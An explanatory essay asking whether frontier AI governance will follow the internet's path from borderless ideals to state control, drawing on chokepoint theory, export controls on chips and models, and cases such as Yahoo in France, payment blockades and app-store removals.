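# Whether frontier AI governance will follow the internet from borderless ideals back to state control

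## How the internet and frontier AI are built, and where a state can act on them

The internet is a worldwide system of separately owned computer networks that exchange data under shared technical rules. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text, produce computer code and carry out tasks for users. Both cross borders easily, but both depend on equipment and companies located in particular countries. In the 1990s many people expected the internet's reach across borders to matter more than where its equipment and companies were located, and they turned out to be largely wrong. Whether AI will go the same way depends on how each is built.

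### One web request

Suppose a woman in Ankara types example.com into her phone's browser. Machines on the internet find one another by IP address, a number that identifies a connection to the network, so the browser first looks up the site's address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The computer that answers usually belongs to her internet service provider (ISP), the company that sells her the connection. If it does not already have the address, it queries servers higher up in the system, which for names ending in .com are run by Verisign, a company in Virginia. The browser then sends its request to the ISP, which passes it on to other networks. The request travels through an exchange point or two, and quite possibly an undersea cable, before it reaches the site's server, which sends the page back.

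A 2016 paper from the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior network engineers, lists eight ways to make a phone's request to a server fail (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering*). Someone can keep the phone from sending the request or the server from replying, stop the traffic in either direction on the networks between them, or make the DNS return the wrong address for the server. Anyone who wants to block something usually controls only one or two of the parts involved, so a government mostly has to find a company that controls one and order it to block the request.

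The ISP is the obvious place for a state to act. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues) points out that a state can easily list its ISPs, that they plainly fall under its jurisdiction, and that they can identify the domestic and foreign traffic of all their users. A state can also filter at the international gateways, but a filter there misses traffic between people inside the country.

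The effect of a state's order on the DNS depends largely on who receives it. If Turkey orders Turkish ISPs to give a false answer for a name, only their customers are affected, and those customers can switch to another DNS service. This happened in 2014, when Turkey tried to block Twitter and YouTube this way. To stop people from switching, Turkish ISPs announced false routes that diverted traffic meant for the DNS services of Google and OpenDNS. *Digital Control* (Lenz, Volpert and colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode in a comparison of twenty countries. An order to the top-level registry can remove the name for the whole world, including places where the site is lawful, although the owner may register a new name.

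The site's owner may live in Ohio and have nothing in Turkey that a Turkish court could seize. But the owner probably rents the server from a cloud company, and may pay a content delivery network to keep copies of the site close to its readers, perhaps in Istanbul. Another company, a certificate authority, confirms the site's identity so that the connection can be encrypted. Encryption hides which page the woman is reading but usually not the site's name, so an ISP under orders can block the whole site much more easily than one article. When a newer technique began to hide the site's name as well, China blocked every connection that used it in 2020, including harmless ones, according to Hall and colleagues.

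An intermediary is a company that others must go through to reach users or supplies. Some intermediaries, such as search engines, app stores and card networks, carry none of a site's traffic but can make the site hard to find or stop it from earning money. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007), a review of Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu's book on the subject, reports their observation that users can work around such restrictions but most won't. An intermediary or supplier with few substitutes is a chokepoint. An internet provider's DNS server is a poor chokepoint because a user can switch to another in a minute. The .com registry is a good one for acting on any business that depends on a .com name.

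Companies can often infer a user's country from an IP address, even though the address doesn't include it. According to Kerr, commercial services could already place users in the right country with up to 99 percent accuracy, though a determined user could evade them fairly easily. This matters because a company that knows where its users are can obey French law in France and American law in America.

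### One frontier model

Training a frontier model requires graphics processing units or similar chips, which perform enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Few companies can supply them. Nvidia, in California, is the largest designer. TSMC, in Taiwan, does most of the advanced manufacturing and needs lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. Buyers install the chips in data centres, which have fixed locations and use a lot of electricity. People in the field call the chips and data centres together "compute".

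The developer then runs a training program over text, images and other data from across the internet. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from nominees of more than thirty countries and international bodies. Some developers own their chips and others rent them from specialized providers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

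The training run produces a set of numbers called weights. These models are built on neural networks, programs made of simple processing units with connections between them, and each weight is the strength of one connection. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. The developer then saves them in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. Training needs a warehouse full of machines and a grid connection, but a person could carry the resulting file out of the building on a pocket-sized drive, since a trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte.

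The developer then trains the model further, using less computing power and more human labour, before building a product around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, a system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters to the model GPT-5.

The developer can then keep the weights on its own servers or a cloud company's and sell access over the internet. This is a hosted model. A question to a hosted model is an ordinary web request that passes through the same ISP and DNS, usually with an account and often a bank card attached, so Turkey could block it wherever it could block example.com. The provider can also choose to refuse Turkish customers. Alternatively, the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. There is then no provider between the user and the model for a state to give orders to, and the weights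 may come without the hosted product's filters.

Hosting a model does not fully prevent others from copying its capabilities. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but that it can spread capabilities even from models whose weights stay private. They add that techniques for spreading a training run over several data centres have made some projects less dependent on one big site. This makes compute somewhat harder for a state to control than it would be if every training run needed a single large site.

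A state can therefore control compute, weights and deployment (how people get to use a finished model) in very different ways. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, Vermeer (2024) concludes that non-physical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones and that effective regimes have mostly focused on physical ones. If the pattern holds, chips should be easier to control than weights. But four cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and Vermeer chose them largely because people were already proposing them as analogies for AI. Hosted models also don't fit neatly into either category, because they are software running on someone's machines in a known place.

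### What state control means

State control here means a state's ability to make its law effective on most people without excessive effort or expense. In *Against Cyberanarchy*, an early reply to those who thought the internet was beyond the reach of national law, Goldsmith notes that Tobago can pass a law to bind the whole world, but the law's real reach depends on Tobago's ability to enforce it. In general, a state can enforce its law against people who are on its territory or have assets there, people against whom a foreign court will uphold its judgments, and people whom another country will extradite. Foreign courts and extradition are of limited help because courts often refuse judgments that clash with their own country's policy, and extradition treaties normally require that the act be a crime in both countries.

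The state is left mostly with what it controls at home, and Goldsmith argues that this is often enough. A government can punish local users, put duties on local ISPs, or regulate the hardware and software through which foreign material arrives. Each measure makes the foreign source harder to reach. Some people will make the effort anyway, but "regulation need not be perfect to be effective".

Leakage is the share of an activity that continues despite a control, and how much of it is acceptable depends on the law's purpose. Kerr compares copyright law with Chinese censorship. Copyright law works tolerably well if rights holders sell enough to keep creating, no matter how many people copy songs for free, whereas Chinese censorship fails at its aim if millions of people can get around it.

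The definition of control also has to include what a state gives up to block material, as Iran shows. Lenz and colleagues report that from 28 February 2026, after the outbreak of war, Iran cut its external internet traffic by about 98 percent while keeping a domestic network running and letting politically vetted users through. This must have stopped nearly all blocked material, along with most of the ordinary business that Iranians do with the outside world. A state that has to give up nearly all of its external traffic to stop some of it has control only at a heavy loss.

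### Localization, chokepoints and fragmentation

States have regained control of the internet mainly in three ways, and each has a possible counterpart in AI.

Data localization is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country, which puts the data within reach of local courts and inspectors. The OECD finds that the term has no single accepted definition and that the rules vary widely in strictness. Sweden requires companies to keep accounting records in the country for seven years but does not forbid copies abroad. Australia requires local storage of electronic health records but allows access from overseas when a patient or registered healthcare provider there needs it. At the strict end, according to the OECD, a 2019 Indonesian regulation requires all data to be managed, processed and stored in Indonesia unless the necessary storage technology is not available there. The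 equivalent demand for AI is that models run in domestic data centres, or that the government have some chips and models of its own under its jurisdiction, a goal often called sovereign AI.

A state regulates through a chokepoint when it makes a company with few substitutes enforce its rules. On the internet, these rules usually cover what the company carries or whom it serves. With AI, they can also cover what the company sells, mainly through export controls, which require government permission to send goods, software or technology abroad.

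Fragmentation is the division of a shared network or technology into national or bloc versions. A fragmented internet is popularly called a splinternet. In *Internet Fragmentation*, Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016) distinguish fragmentation "of" the internet, where the underlying machinery no longer connects everyone to everyone, from fragmentation "on" the internet, where the machinery works but people in different countries cannot reach the same things. Most government measures cause fragmentation "on" the internet. The distinction applies reasonably well to AI. Two blocs could use incompatible chips and software, or they could use much the same technology but block each other's models.

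The three mechanisms overlap. Drake and colleagues count local-storage rules as a form of governmental fragmentation, and a firewall works only because the state can command the companies that run the gateways. Many localization rules and blocked suppliers can also add up to fragmentation that no one intended.

### From 1996 and from 2022

In February 1996, John Perry Barlow, co-founder of a civil liberties group, told governments that they had no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". Weitzner quotes the line in *Law and Order in Cyberspace* as typical of the time. The United States then hosted most of the internet's core infrastructure and largely left the engineers to run it. Komaitis (2026) argues in *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border* that the whole arrangement depended on this restraint. In 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance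 prompted many governments to consider keeping data within their borders, and in 2016 the United States gave up its formal oversight of the internet's naming system. By 2026, the democracies that Lenz and colleagues examined relied mainly on legal regulation, while China combined a national filter with heavy penalties for platforms that fail to police their users.

Unlike with the internet, the state acted on AI's supply chain before most of the public had used the product. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Controls on the models themselves came later. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). That October China proposed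 export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites and apps, and that it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases.

The Chinese draft treats a model on a foreign server, a model behind a website and a model that anyone can download as three different problems, which seems right. To usefully answer whether states will take control of AI, one has to specify the control, the part of AI it acts on, and how much leakage it can allow and still serve its purpose. A chip rule meant to keep a rival a year or two behind can succeed even if smugglers get some chips through. A rule meant to keep a dangerous model out of everyone's hands may fail as soon as one copy of the weights reaches a public website.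 A ban on a foreign chatbot is closer to ordinary internet blocking. If most people stop using the service, the government may have what it wanted, even though determined users can still get in.

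## Theories of why the internet would or would not escape the state

Barlow (1996), in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, claimed that governments had no right to rule online, since nobody there had consented to it, and no means of doing so. He wrote the text in Davos just as President Clinton signed a telecommunications law under which, Barlow complained in his covering email, swearing online could cost someone $250,000. Barlow accepted that states would go on ruling people's bodies and claimed immunity only for their "virtual selves". This concession turned out to matter a great deal, because states can reach internet users through their bodies and, in most cases, through their internet providers and bank accounts.

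### Why law follows borders

The lawyers David Johnson and David Post supplied the argument behind the slogan in *Law And Borders* (1996). The paper gives four reasons why law follows territorial borders and argues that the internet undermines all of them.

The most basic is power, because enforcing a law requires physical control over people and things. The United States does not impose its trademark law on a Brazilian business in Brazil, partly because it would have to use force on Brazilian territory. Johnson and Post argue that online messages enter a country unnoticed and in volumes that no government has the staff to inspect. A determined user can also make a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

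The effects of offline conduct are also mostly local. A "Jones' Restaurant" in Rio de Janeiro takes no customers from one in Oslo, so Brazil and Norway can each apply their own trademark law without conflict. A website in Brazil, by contrast, affects Brazilians no more than a website in Belgium does.

When nearly everyone a law binds and affects lives in one place, it makes sense for those people to write it. But a website's users may live anywhere, so Johnson and Post concluded that no territorial public had a more legitimate claim than any other to govern what happens online, and that the users themselves had the most legitimate claim.

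Finally, travellers who cross a border know that the rules may change. Internet users in 1996 usually did not know where a server was, and even a domain name ending in .uk could belong to a machine outside Britain.

Minnesota's attorney general had claimed authority over a foreign gambling site because Minnesota residents could open it. Johnson and Post warned that, by the same reasoning, Singapore and Iraq could regulate American websites, and anyone who published online would have to obey every country's laws at once.

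They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, with screens and passwords as its border, and letting its users and system operators make the rules. They wanted states to give these rule-makers roughly the deference given to churches, clubs and stock exchanges, as long as the rules did not harm the vital interests of people who never went online. They expected attempts to police electronic borders to fail in any country that wanted to take part in global commerce. A government that wanted to keep some material out would have to ban the internet altogether or try to impose its will on the whole network.

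### The replies

Goldsmith thought that Johnson and Post misunderstood the offline world, where countries had been regulating foreign conduct for its local effects for decades. In Hartford Fire, the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers because their conduct, though legal in England, had substantial effects in the United States. Overlapping jurisdiction is awkward, but it comes with any cross-border business, and nobody treats it as a reason to let reinsurers govern themselves.

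He also distinguished default laws, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, from mandatory laws, which apply whatever the parties want, often because they protect someone else. He was happy to let users choose their default laws, as customers on Dell's website already did when they agreed to Texas law. But two people in a chat room cannot consent on behalf of the neighbour they defame or the novelist whose book they copy. Johnson and Post did make an exception for outsiders' vital interests, but libel, fraud and copyright all involve outsiders, so the exception undoes much of their proposal.

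The two sides also read one early case differently. In December 1995 the Bavarian justice ministry threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an online service, for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups for Germans alone, so it blocked them for all its customers worldwide. Sceptics of regulation saw this as one country's law affecting users everywhere. Goldsmith noted that CompuServe then gave its German customers blocking software and began looking for a way to filter in Germany only, and that the German parliament made access providers liable if they knew of illegal material and failed to use reasonable technical means to block it. He expected filtering and identification to keep getting cheaper until website operators, like newspaper publishers, could control where their material was available and be held responsible for harm there.

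In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, an essay from January 2000, Lessig agreed with the sceptics that the internet of the time was hard to regulate, but disagreed about why. Its basic protocols moved data without identifying the sender or the kind of content. That made the law hard to apply, but engineers had chosen this design and could add to it. Lessig argued that software and hardware regulate behaviour much as law does, and that whoever writes the code sets the rules. Businesses wanted to know who their customers were, so they were already building systems to certify a user's age, nationality or profession. He predicted that these systems, together with content ratings, could make the internet easy to regulate without any government mandate. Goldsmith saw such tools as a solution to a legal problem, but Lessig feared they would destroy anonymity and free speech.

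Goldsmith and Wu (2006), in *Who Controls the Internet*, used a decade of cases to argue that governments had repeatedly got their way. Movius (2007) explains in her review that states do this by coercing and controlling local intermediaries. Even eBay, which described itself as a self-governing community, relied on American courts and police to deal with fraud and enforce contracts. Goldsmith and Wu also thought that a bordered internet was mostly a good thing, because people in different countries want different rules.

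Movius accepted the book's main point but thought it was overstated. She wrote that Barlow was an easy target and that most people who expected the state to weaken had made more careful claims. She also found a problem with one of the book's main examples. When a French court told Yahoo to keep Nazi items from French users, the company removed them for everyone, so the case shows a state prevailing over a company but hardly shows technology enforcing a national border online. The argument that national rules reflect what people want is also hard to accept where a government uses its borders to restrict human rights, as China does.

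### How the forecasts fared

For some years, the forecast of a borderless internet was close to official American policy. Goldsmith (2018) recalls in *The Failure of Internet Freedom* that Ira Magaziner, who ran internet policy for President Clinton, called censorship "effectively impossible". In 2000 Clinton likened China's efforts to censor the internet to trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall". By 2018 China was blocking Facebook, Google, YouTube, Twitter and Instagram, and had domestic replacements for them. It punished writers who broke its speech rules and was tightening control of the tools people use to get around its filters.

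China is an especially hard case for Johnson and Post because they had allowed for countries that didn't care about trade, and China did care. By Goldsmith's account, it had nearly 800 million internet users and four of the world's largest internet firms. Johnson and Post had described a choice between banning the network and ruling all of it, but China filtered traffic at the border and made the companies inside obey. Iran came much closer to the ban they described when it cut nearly all its external traffic in 2026, and it suffered the loss they predicted.

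They were right that determined users disguise their location and that companies face contradictory laws, but they wrongly inferred that most users would do what determined users can. Goldsmith's forecast that websites would learn to sort users by country has held up well, since commercial services could place nearly all users in the right country by 2007. He also expected the harmonization of laws between countries to play an important role. That forecast looks weaker, given that twenty years later he was describing countries that reject American values online and impose their own.

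Lessig was right about identification, and mostly right that businesses would introduce it first. Governments then built on what businesses had done. By 2018, for example, China was developing a real-name registration system to end online anonymity.

Barlow never gave up the claim. In Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence*, he pointed out that lawsuits had shut down the file-sharing services Napster and Megaupload but not BitTorrent, a protocol for sharing files. Courts could close the first two because they were companies, but a protocol has no central operator to sue. He admitted that independence had never been "a slam dunk" and took work by activists.

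### Why a distributed network grew hubs

Goldsmith and Wu showed that states could control intermediaries. This doesn't explain why any intermediaries were big enough to be worth controlling, since engineers had designed the internet so that no point in it mattered more than any other.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) gives an economic answer. New members of a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. A service also becomes more useful as more people join it, and the organisations at the centre learn faster than the rest. A small lead therefore grows, and leaving becomes difficult unless everyone else leaves too. SWIFT, the cooperative through which banks send one another payment instructions, connected about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and no major bank could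 easily do without it.

The internet became concentrated in much the same way. About 300 cables carry 97 percent of the traffic between continents. When a ship's anchor cut two of them near Egypt in 2008, much of the Middle East and South Asia went offline. American law helped to concentrate the business side. Section 230, part of the telecommunications law that provoked Barlow, protected companies from liability for what their users posted. Farrell and Newman argue that this let firms like Facebook and YouTube grow very fast without checking what people uploaded. Section 230 kept the state away from online speech, but it also helped to create the large companies through which states could later reach that speech.

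A state with authority over a hub can use it to collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Either use requires laws and agencies that let the state give the hub orders, not just a hub within its borders. Farrell and Newman illustrate this by comparing finance with the internet. The United States and its allies could both monitor SWIFT and exclude countries from it. On the internet, the United States could demand data from American companies but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off from the network.

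Farrell and Newman present their two cases as a test of plausibility, and two cases can't establish a general law. The theory also covers only networks that centralize, and they say a commodity with many suppliers would probably behave differently. Still, the theory fits AI chips, which they did not study. Export control law already gave American officials the power to stop sales, so the United States had both the hub and the institution, and it used them in October 2022.

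The theory is less clear about how long such power lasts. Political scientists such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected one-sided dependence to fade as other hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman reply that hubs reinforce themselves in the short to medium term, but allow that networks may change in the longer term. A government that uses a chokepoint gives its targets a good reason to build a way around it.

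### Self-governance and American restraint

Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, does not accept that the borderless idea failed. He took part in the disputes over who should run the internet's naming system. Interviewed in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), he grants that governments remain very powerful. But he thinks that people who scoff at Barlow overlook ICANN, the non-profit corporation that has coordinated domain names since 1998 and has been independent of the US government since 2016. In his view, ICANN is a working global institution that the internet's users and engineers set up outside the system of states.

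He admits that ICANN sidelined critics who won seats on its board, then abolished the elections, and avoided real accountability for years. ICANN may also be a limited example. Everyone gains from having a single directory of names, so most governments have little reason to fight ICANN over its routine work. They have more reason to fight over gambling, libel and political speech, where one country often sees another's law as interference. ICANN is decent evidence that a network's users can govern its shared technical functions, but not that they can govern each other's conduct against a state's wishes.

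A less flattering explanation for why self-governance worked is the American restraint that Komaitis describes. Farrell and Newman recount an episode that shows its limits. In the 1990s Jon Postel, an engineer who helped lead the early internet, planned to hand its naming system to a new global body with help from a UN agency. The US government threatened him with criminal sanctions until he backed down. It then chose ICANN, a Californian corporation, to run the system under a contract that gave the Commerce Department an implicit veto.

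If Komaitis is right, the borderless period was largely an American policy, and other states later sought the kind of control that the United States had held all along. He argues that they moved data and cloud services home mainly out of caution, because they could not rule out that Washington would one day use its position against them. He probably understates how much they had already seen Washington do. Goldsmith's 2018 essay lists real provocations, including the State Department's 2009 request that Twitter delay maintenance during protests in Iran, and the Snowden documents, which showed the National Security Agency demanding foreigners' data from Google, Yahoo and Facebook.

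### The same arguments about AI

Mueller sees AI as much the same problem as the internet. In both cases, the infrastructure is global, and territorial governments find it hard to control and are too nationalistic to cooperate. He regards the outcome as open.

The view that states cannot govern open-weight models has the same structure as Johnson and Post's argument. Once people in fifty countries have copied the weights, no provider can withdraw them. Someone may use the model to cause harm in any country, wherever the developer works. A company that publishes weights in one country also makes a decision for people everywhere else, who had no say in it.

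Goldsmith's answer also applies, at least partly. People who run the model live under some state's jurisdiction, and large models need expensive hardware that many users will rent from a cloud company. A state can give orders to that company and to the websites that host the files. This may be enough to stop ordinary businesses, which have assets to lose, from using an unlawful model. It offers much less protection against a few capable people who already have a copy and their own machines.

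An opposite view is that AI never had a borderless period, because it grew up inside a few firms that depended on scarce chips. Figures in *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) support this view. Nvidia supplies 92 percent of the graphics processors in data centres, and TSMC accounts for 65 percent of the world's contract chipmaking. The early internet had nothing quite like this concentration. But the claim fits hardware better than software, because researchers have long shared AI papers and code across borders without asking permission, and developers have done the same with finished models.

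Weymouth's own theory is about how states respond to such concentrated firms. He calls them "digital warlords" because they decide who gets access to advanced AI and on what terms. Nvidia does so partly through CUDA, its proprietary programming interface, which has become the industry standard. Trade law can't restrain these firms because governments wrote it to discipline governments. No single state can easily match them either, because chips, energy, capital and skilled people are spread around the world. Weymouth argues that states therefore form "techno-blocs", selective alliances with both firms and other governments. The firms get markets, cheap energy and stable rules, and the governments get access to the technology and some authority over it. The United States and China try to hold key inputs and deny them to rivals, Gulf states offer money and energy, and the European Union uses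 access to its market to spread its rules.

Weymouth's theory explains why AI companies might want to partner with a state, which the internet theories mostly don't. But he overstates the firms' independence by placing their authority outside state control, since American export controls have bound both Nvidia and Anthropic. The "warlord" label suits the situation of a country with no leading AI firm much better than that of the United States. The theory is also hard to test because Weymouth allows a state to belong to several blocs at once, so almost any pattern of deals would fit.

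### Four conditions for enforcement

None of these works lists the conditions a state must meet to enforce its law on a network or a technology. The following four are inferred from their arguments. They cover only whether a state can enforce a law, not Johnson and Post's question of whether it has the right to.

1. The state has a person or thing within its reach.
2. That person or thing has few substitutes.
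3. Someone can tell who or where the users are.
4. Leakage is low enough for the law's purpose.

Goldsmith argues that a state needs reach, and Farrell and Newman show that this reach can extend far beyond its borders. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have had no presence in America. These firms still had to take notice, largely because of America's importance to the global financial network. A state can therefore act against an offender through something the offender needs, as long as it has the legal power to give orders to whoever controls it.

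Substitutes matter because a government order to one supplier achieves little if customers can switch to another. A lack of substitutes can also be temporary. A chip company that dominates the market today may have a serious foreign competitor in ten years, and export controls may make that happen sooner.

The emphasis on identification comes mainly from Lessig. A company that can tell who and where its users are can obey a law in one place without applying it everywhere. CompuServe could not do this in 1995, so it had to choose between breaking German law and blocking the material for users worldwide. A state doesn't need identification to remove something for everybody, but it does for most other purposes. In AI, the provider of a hosted model can check an account, a bank card and an IP address. A chip exporter has to know who the final buyer is and where the chips end up, which is harder.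 Someone who copies model weights from a friend's drive doesn't have to identify themselves to anyone.

The fourth condition is partly a result of the others, since leakage tends to be high when substitutes are plentiful or nobody can identify the users. Whether it is too high depends on the law. Goldsmith argued that regulation need only make an activity burdensome enough. Movius objects that the people who get around a control may matter out of proportion to their number. A censor might tolerate a million teenagers watching foreign videos but still worry about a hundred organisers. With a dangerous AI model, one person evading the control could be enough to cause concern.

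## Cases in which states governed the internet through intermediaries

In 2000, two French groups sued Yahoo, a Californian search and media company, in Paris. The case depended on whether a website could tell which country its users were in. Yahoo ran auction pages where any adult could list an item. Greenberg (2002), in *A Return to Lilliput*, explains that Yahoo emailed the seller the highest bid and the buyer's contact details, and the buyer and seller then completed the sale without Yahoo. Some sellers on the American site offered Nazi objects, and exhibiting such objects for sale is a crime in France. Yahoo kept these auctions off its French site, but anyone in France could click through to yahoo.com.

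### Yahoo's claim that filtering was impossible

The anti-racism league LICRA and a union of Jewish students sued Yahoo in April 2000. On 22 May, Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered the company to make the Nazi auctions impossible to reach from France. Yahoo answered that it aimed its services at Americans, that its servers were in the United States, and that no technology would let it comply fully. Its co-founder Jerry Yang called the idea of filtering users by nationality "very naïve", according to Rough Type's *The old-world internet*. Gomez asked three experts to check the technical claim: Ben Laurie, François Wallon and Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's early architects.

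The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) reproduces the reasoning behind the experts' estimate that Yahoo could identify 70 percent of French users as being in France. An internet provider gives each customer an IP address from its own block, so the address usually reveals the provider and therefore the country. The French providers' association told the experts that 20.57 percent of connections used addresses that nobody could identify as French, which leaves 79.43 percent. According to a survey, the association's members served 87 percent of people who connected from home. Multiplying the last two figures gives about 69 percent, close to the experts' estimate. Most of the remaining users had multinational providers. AOL's French customers, for example, appeared to be in Virginia.

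Laurie and Wallon proposed asking these remaining users to declare their nationality on their honour. They thought this would bring the success rate close to 90 percent, which implies that about two in three of the remaining users would answer truthfully. Cerf objected that users could lie, and that Yahoo would have to question people all over the world because of a French order. But at the hearing he accepted that Yahoo could locate users in the proportions given in the report.

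Yahoo's own advertising damaged its defence most. The auction site showed banners in French to visitors from France, so Yahoo was already sorting at least some users by country. Gomez reasoned that if this method was as crude as Yahoo claimed, the company was either wasting its money or misleading its advertisers. He also pointed out that Yahoo already refused listings for drugs, human organs and live animals. His suggestion that Yahoo could block deliveries to French addresses was less convincing because, according to Greenberg, buyers and sellers arranged delivery themselves.

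On 20 November, Gomez gave Yahoo three months to comply. After that, each day of delay would cost the company 100,000 francs, or about $13,000 (Tagliabue, 2000, *French Uphold Ruling Against Yahoo on Nazi Sites*).

Later accounts made the technology sound better than it was. Rough Type, summarizing Goldsmith and Wu, reports that the trial revealed the technology was 99 percent accurate and the auction servers were in Sweden. The court's order gives 70 percent and places the auction site in Santa Clara, California. The lower figure means that Gomez was willing to enforce French law with a method he knew would miss many people.

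Geolocation then improved, largely for commercial reasons, as Lessig had expected of identification tools in general. Goldsmith noted in *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*, a newspaper column about the ruling, that firms had developed geolocation for online shops that wanted to vary their marketing and prices by region.

### Why Yahoo changed its policy

In early 2001, Yahoo barred users everywhere from auctioning items associated with hateful and violent groups, but insisted that it had its own reasons. *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre le Racisme* (2006), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, records that the site still offered copies of *Mein Kampf* and stamps and coins with swastikas. The French groups were satisfied anyway and never asked for the fine.

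It isn't clear that France could have collected a fine from Yahoo. Gannon, in *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, writes that Yahoo had physical assets in France, but Bratt and Kugele, in *Who's in Charge?*, and Out-Law News report that it had none. They may mean different companies, since Yahoo France was a separate subsidiary. Gomez threatened both companies with a daily fine in his May order, but only the American parent in his November order. Either way, Yahoo had a French business that it presumably wanted to keep.

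Yahoo also sued in California for a declaration that American courts could not enforce the French orders. It won in November 2001 on free-speech grounds, but according to UNODC's *Yahoo Inc v UEJF and LICRA*, an appeals panel reversed the decision in 2004 because the trial court had no jurisdiction over the French groups. In 2006, eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit reheard the case and dismissed it six to five, without settling the free-speech question. Three of the six thought the court lacked jurisdiction, and the other three thought the dispute was premature. The lead opinion added that American courts don't enforce foreign fines. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

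Yahoo changed its policy under threat of a fine that France never imposed and that American courts were unlikely to enforce. It may have had its own reasons, or it may have cared more about its reputation and its French customers than about the fine. The second explanation is more plausible because Yahoo later agreed to filter political material when China made this a condition of entering its market. By 2005, Yang's position was that "we have to comply with local law".

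### Payment networks

Some operators tried to keep their operations out of every state's reach. One company offered web hosting from Sealand, an old sea platform off the English coast whose owners claimed it was a sovereign state. Gannon recounts that this went wrong because the company still needed card companies to take its customers' money, telecoms firms to carry its data and internet providers to deliver it to users. All of these had offices in ordinary countries and obeyed their laws.

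Online casinos also relied on banks and card networks to collect payments. Many operated legally from places such as Antigua and Gibraltar, where American prosecutors could do little to them directly. In 2006 Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which barred gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful online bets and led to rules requiring banks and card networks to block such payments. PartyGaming, a large poker company listed on the London Stock Exchange, stopped taking real-money bets from Americans almost immediately, while its privately owned rivals PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed in the American market.

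A federal indictment from April 2011 alleges that these rivals got around the card networks by disguising gamblers' payments as purchases from fake online shops that sold things like jewellery and golf balls. Prosecutors also seized the companies' .com names, and PokerStars left the American market. In 2012 it agreed to pay $731 million to settle the government's civil case. The payment rules had driven out the most cautious firm within weeks, but driving out the others took criminal charges and domain seizures. Smaller offshore sites still take American bets, some in cryptocurrency, which avoids the card networks.

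The same payment companies cut off WikiLeaks in 2010 without any such law. After the site began publishing secret American diplomatic cables in November, Amazon stopped hosting it after a call from the office of Senator Joe Lieberman. Within days, PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling donations to the site. No court had ordered the companies to act. PayPal cited a letter in which the State Department had called the publication illegal, and Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service.

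According to WikiLeaks, the payment blockade had destroyed 95 percent of its revenue by October 2011. The cables remained online, however, because supporters had copied them to hundreds of other sites.

The case also shows how a government can get results without defending its position in court. WikiLeaks could still sue the payment companies' local partners, and in 2013 Iceland's supreme court ordered one to resume processing donations. By then WikiLeaks had gone more than two years without most of its income.

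### App stores

Before Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, allies of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny offered an app that told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party in their district. Russian officials demanded that Apple and Google remove it and threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia. Both companies removed it on 17 September, the first day of voting.

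Germany, a democracy, had already used this kind of pressure. Tagliabue recalls that in 1998 a Bavarian judge sentenced the former head of CompuServe's German affiliate to two years in jail over pornography on the service, though a higher court later overturned the verdict. A state can prosecute a manager who lives there even if the company keeps its servers abroad.

Some people could still get the app after the Russian removals, mainly on Android, where users can install an app from a file without going through the store. iPhone users had no easy way to do this, so Apple was the more effective chokepoint. The voting advice also circulated online in other forms. But the election lasted only three days, so the government didn't need to keep the app away from people for long. A control that users can get around in a week may be enough if the event is over by then.

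China has used app stores to support its network filters. Apple told American senators that in 2017 it removed 674 virtual private network apps from its Chinese store. Many people use these apps, which encrypt their connections, to get past the filters. A customer with an account in another country's store could still download the apps, but most people don't have one.

A company can escape some of this pressure by leaving, although that may be expensive. Google's Russian subsidiary went bankrupt after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The law firm Noerr's briefing *Enforcement of Russian judgments poses threat to Western companies* lists fines for refusing to restrict prohibited information among the claims against the subsidiary. In December 2025 the subsidiary's liquidator tried to seize Google assets in France to recover a €110 million dividend that the subsidiary had paid before the invasion,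 according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's French Assets Targeted by Its Defunct Russian Unit* (2025). Noerr considers success in France far from guaranteed but mentions reports that South Africa had already recognised the Russian judgment. If other countries follow, companies will have to consider their assets in third countries as well as in Russia.

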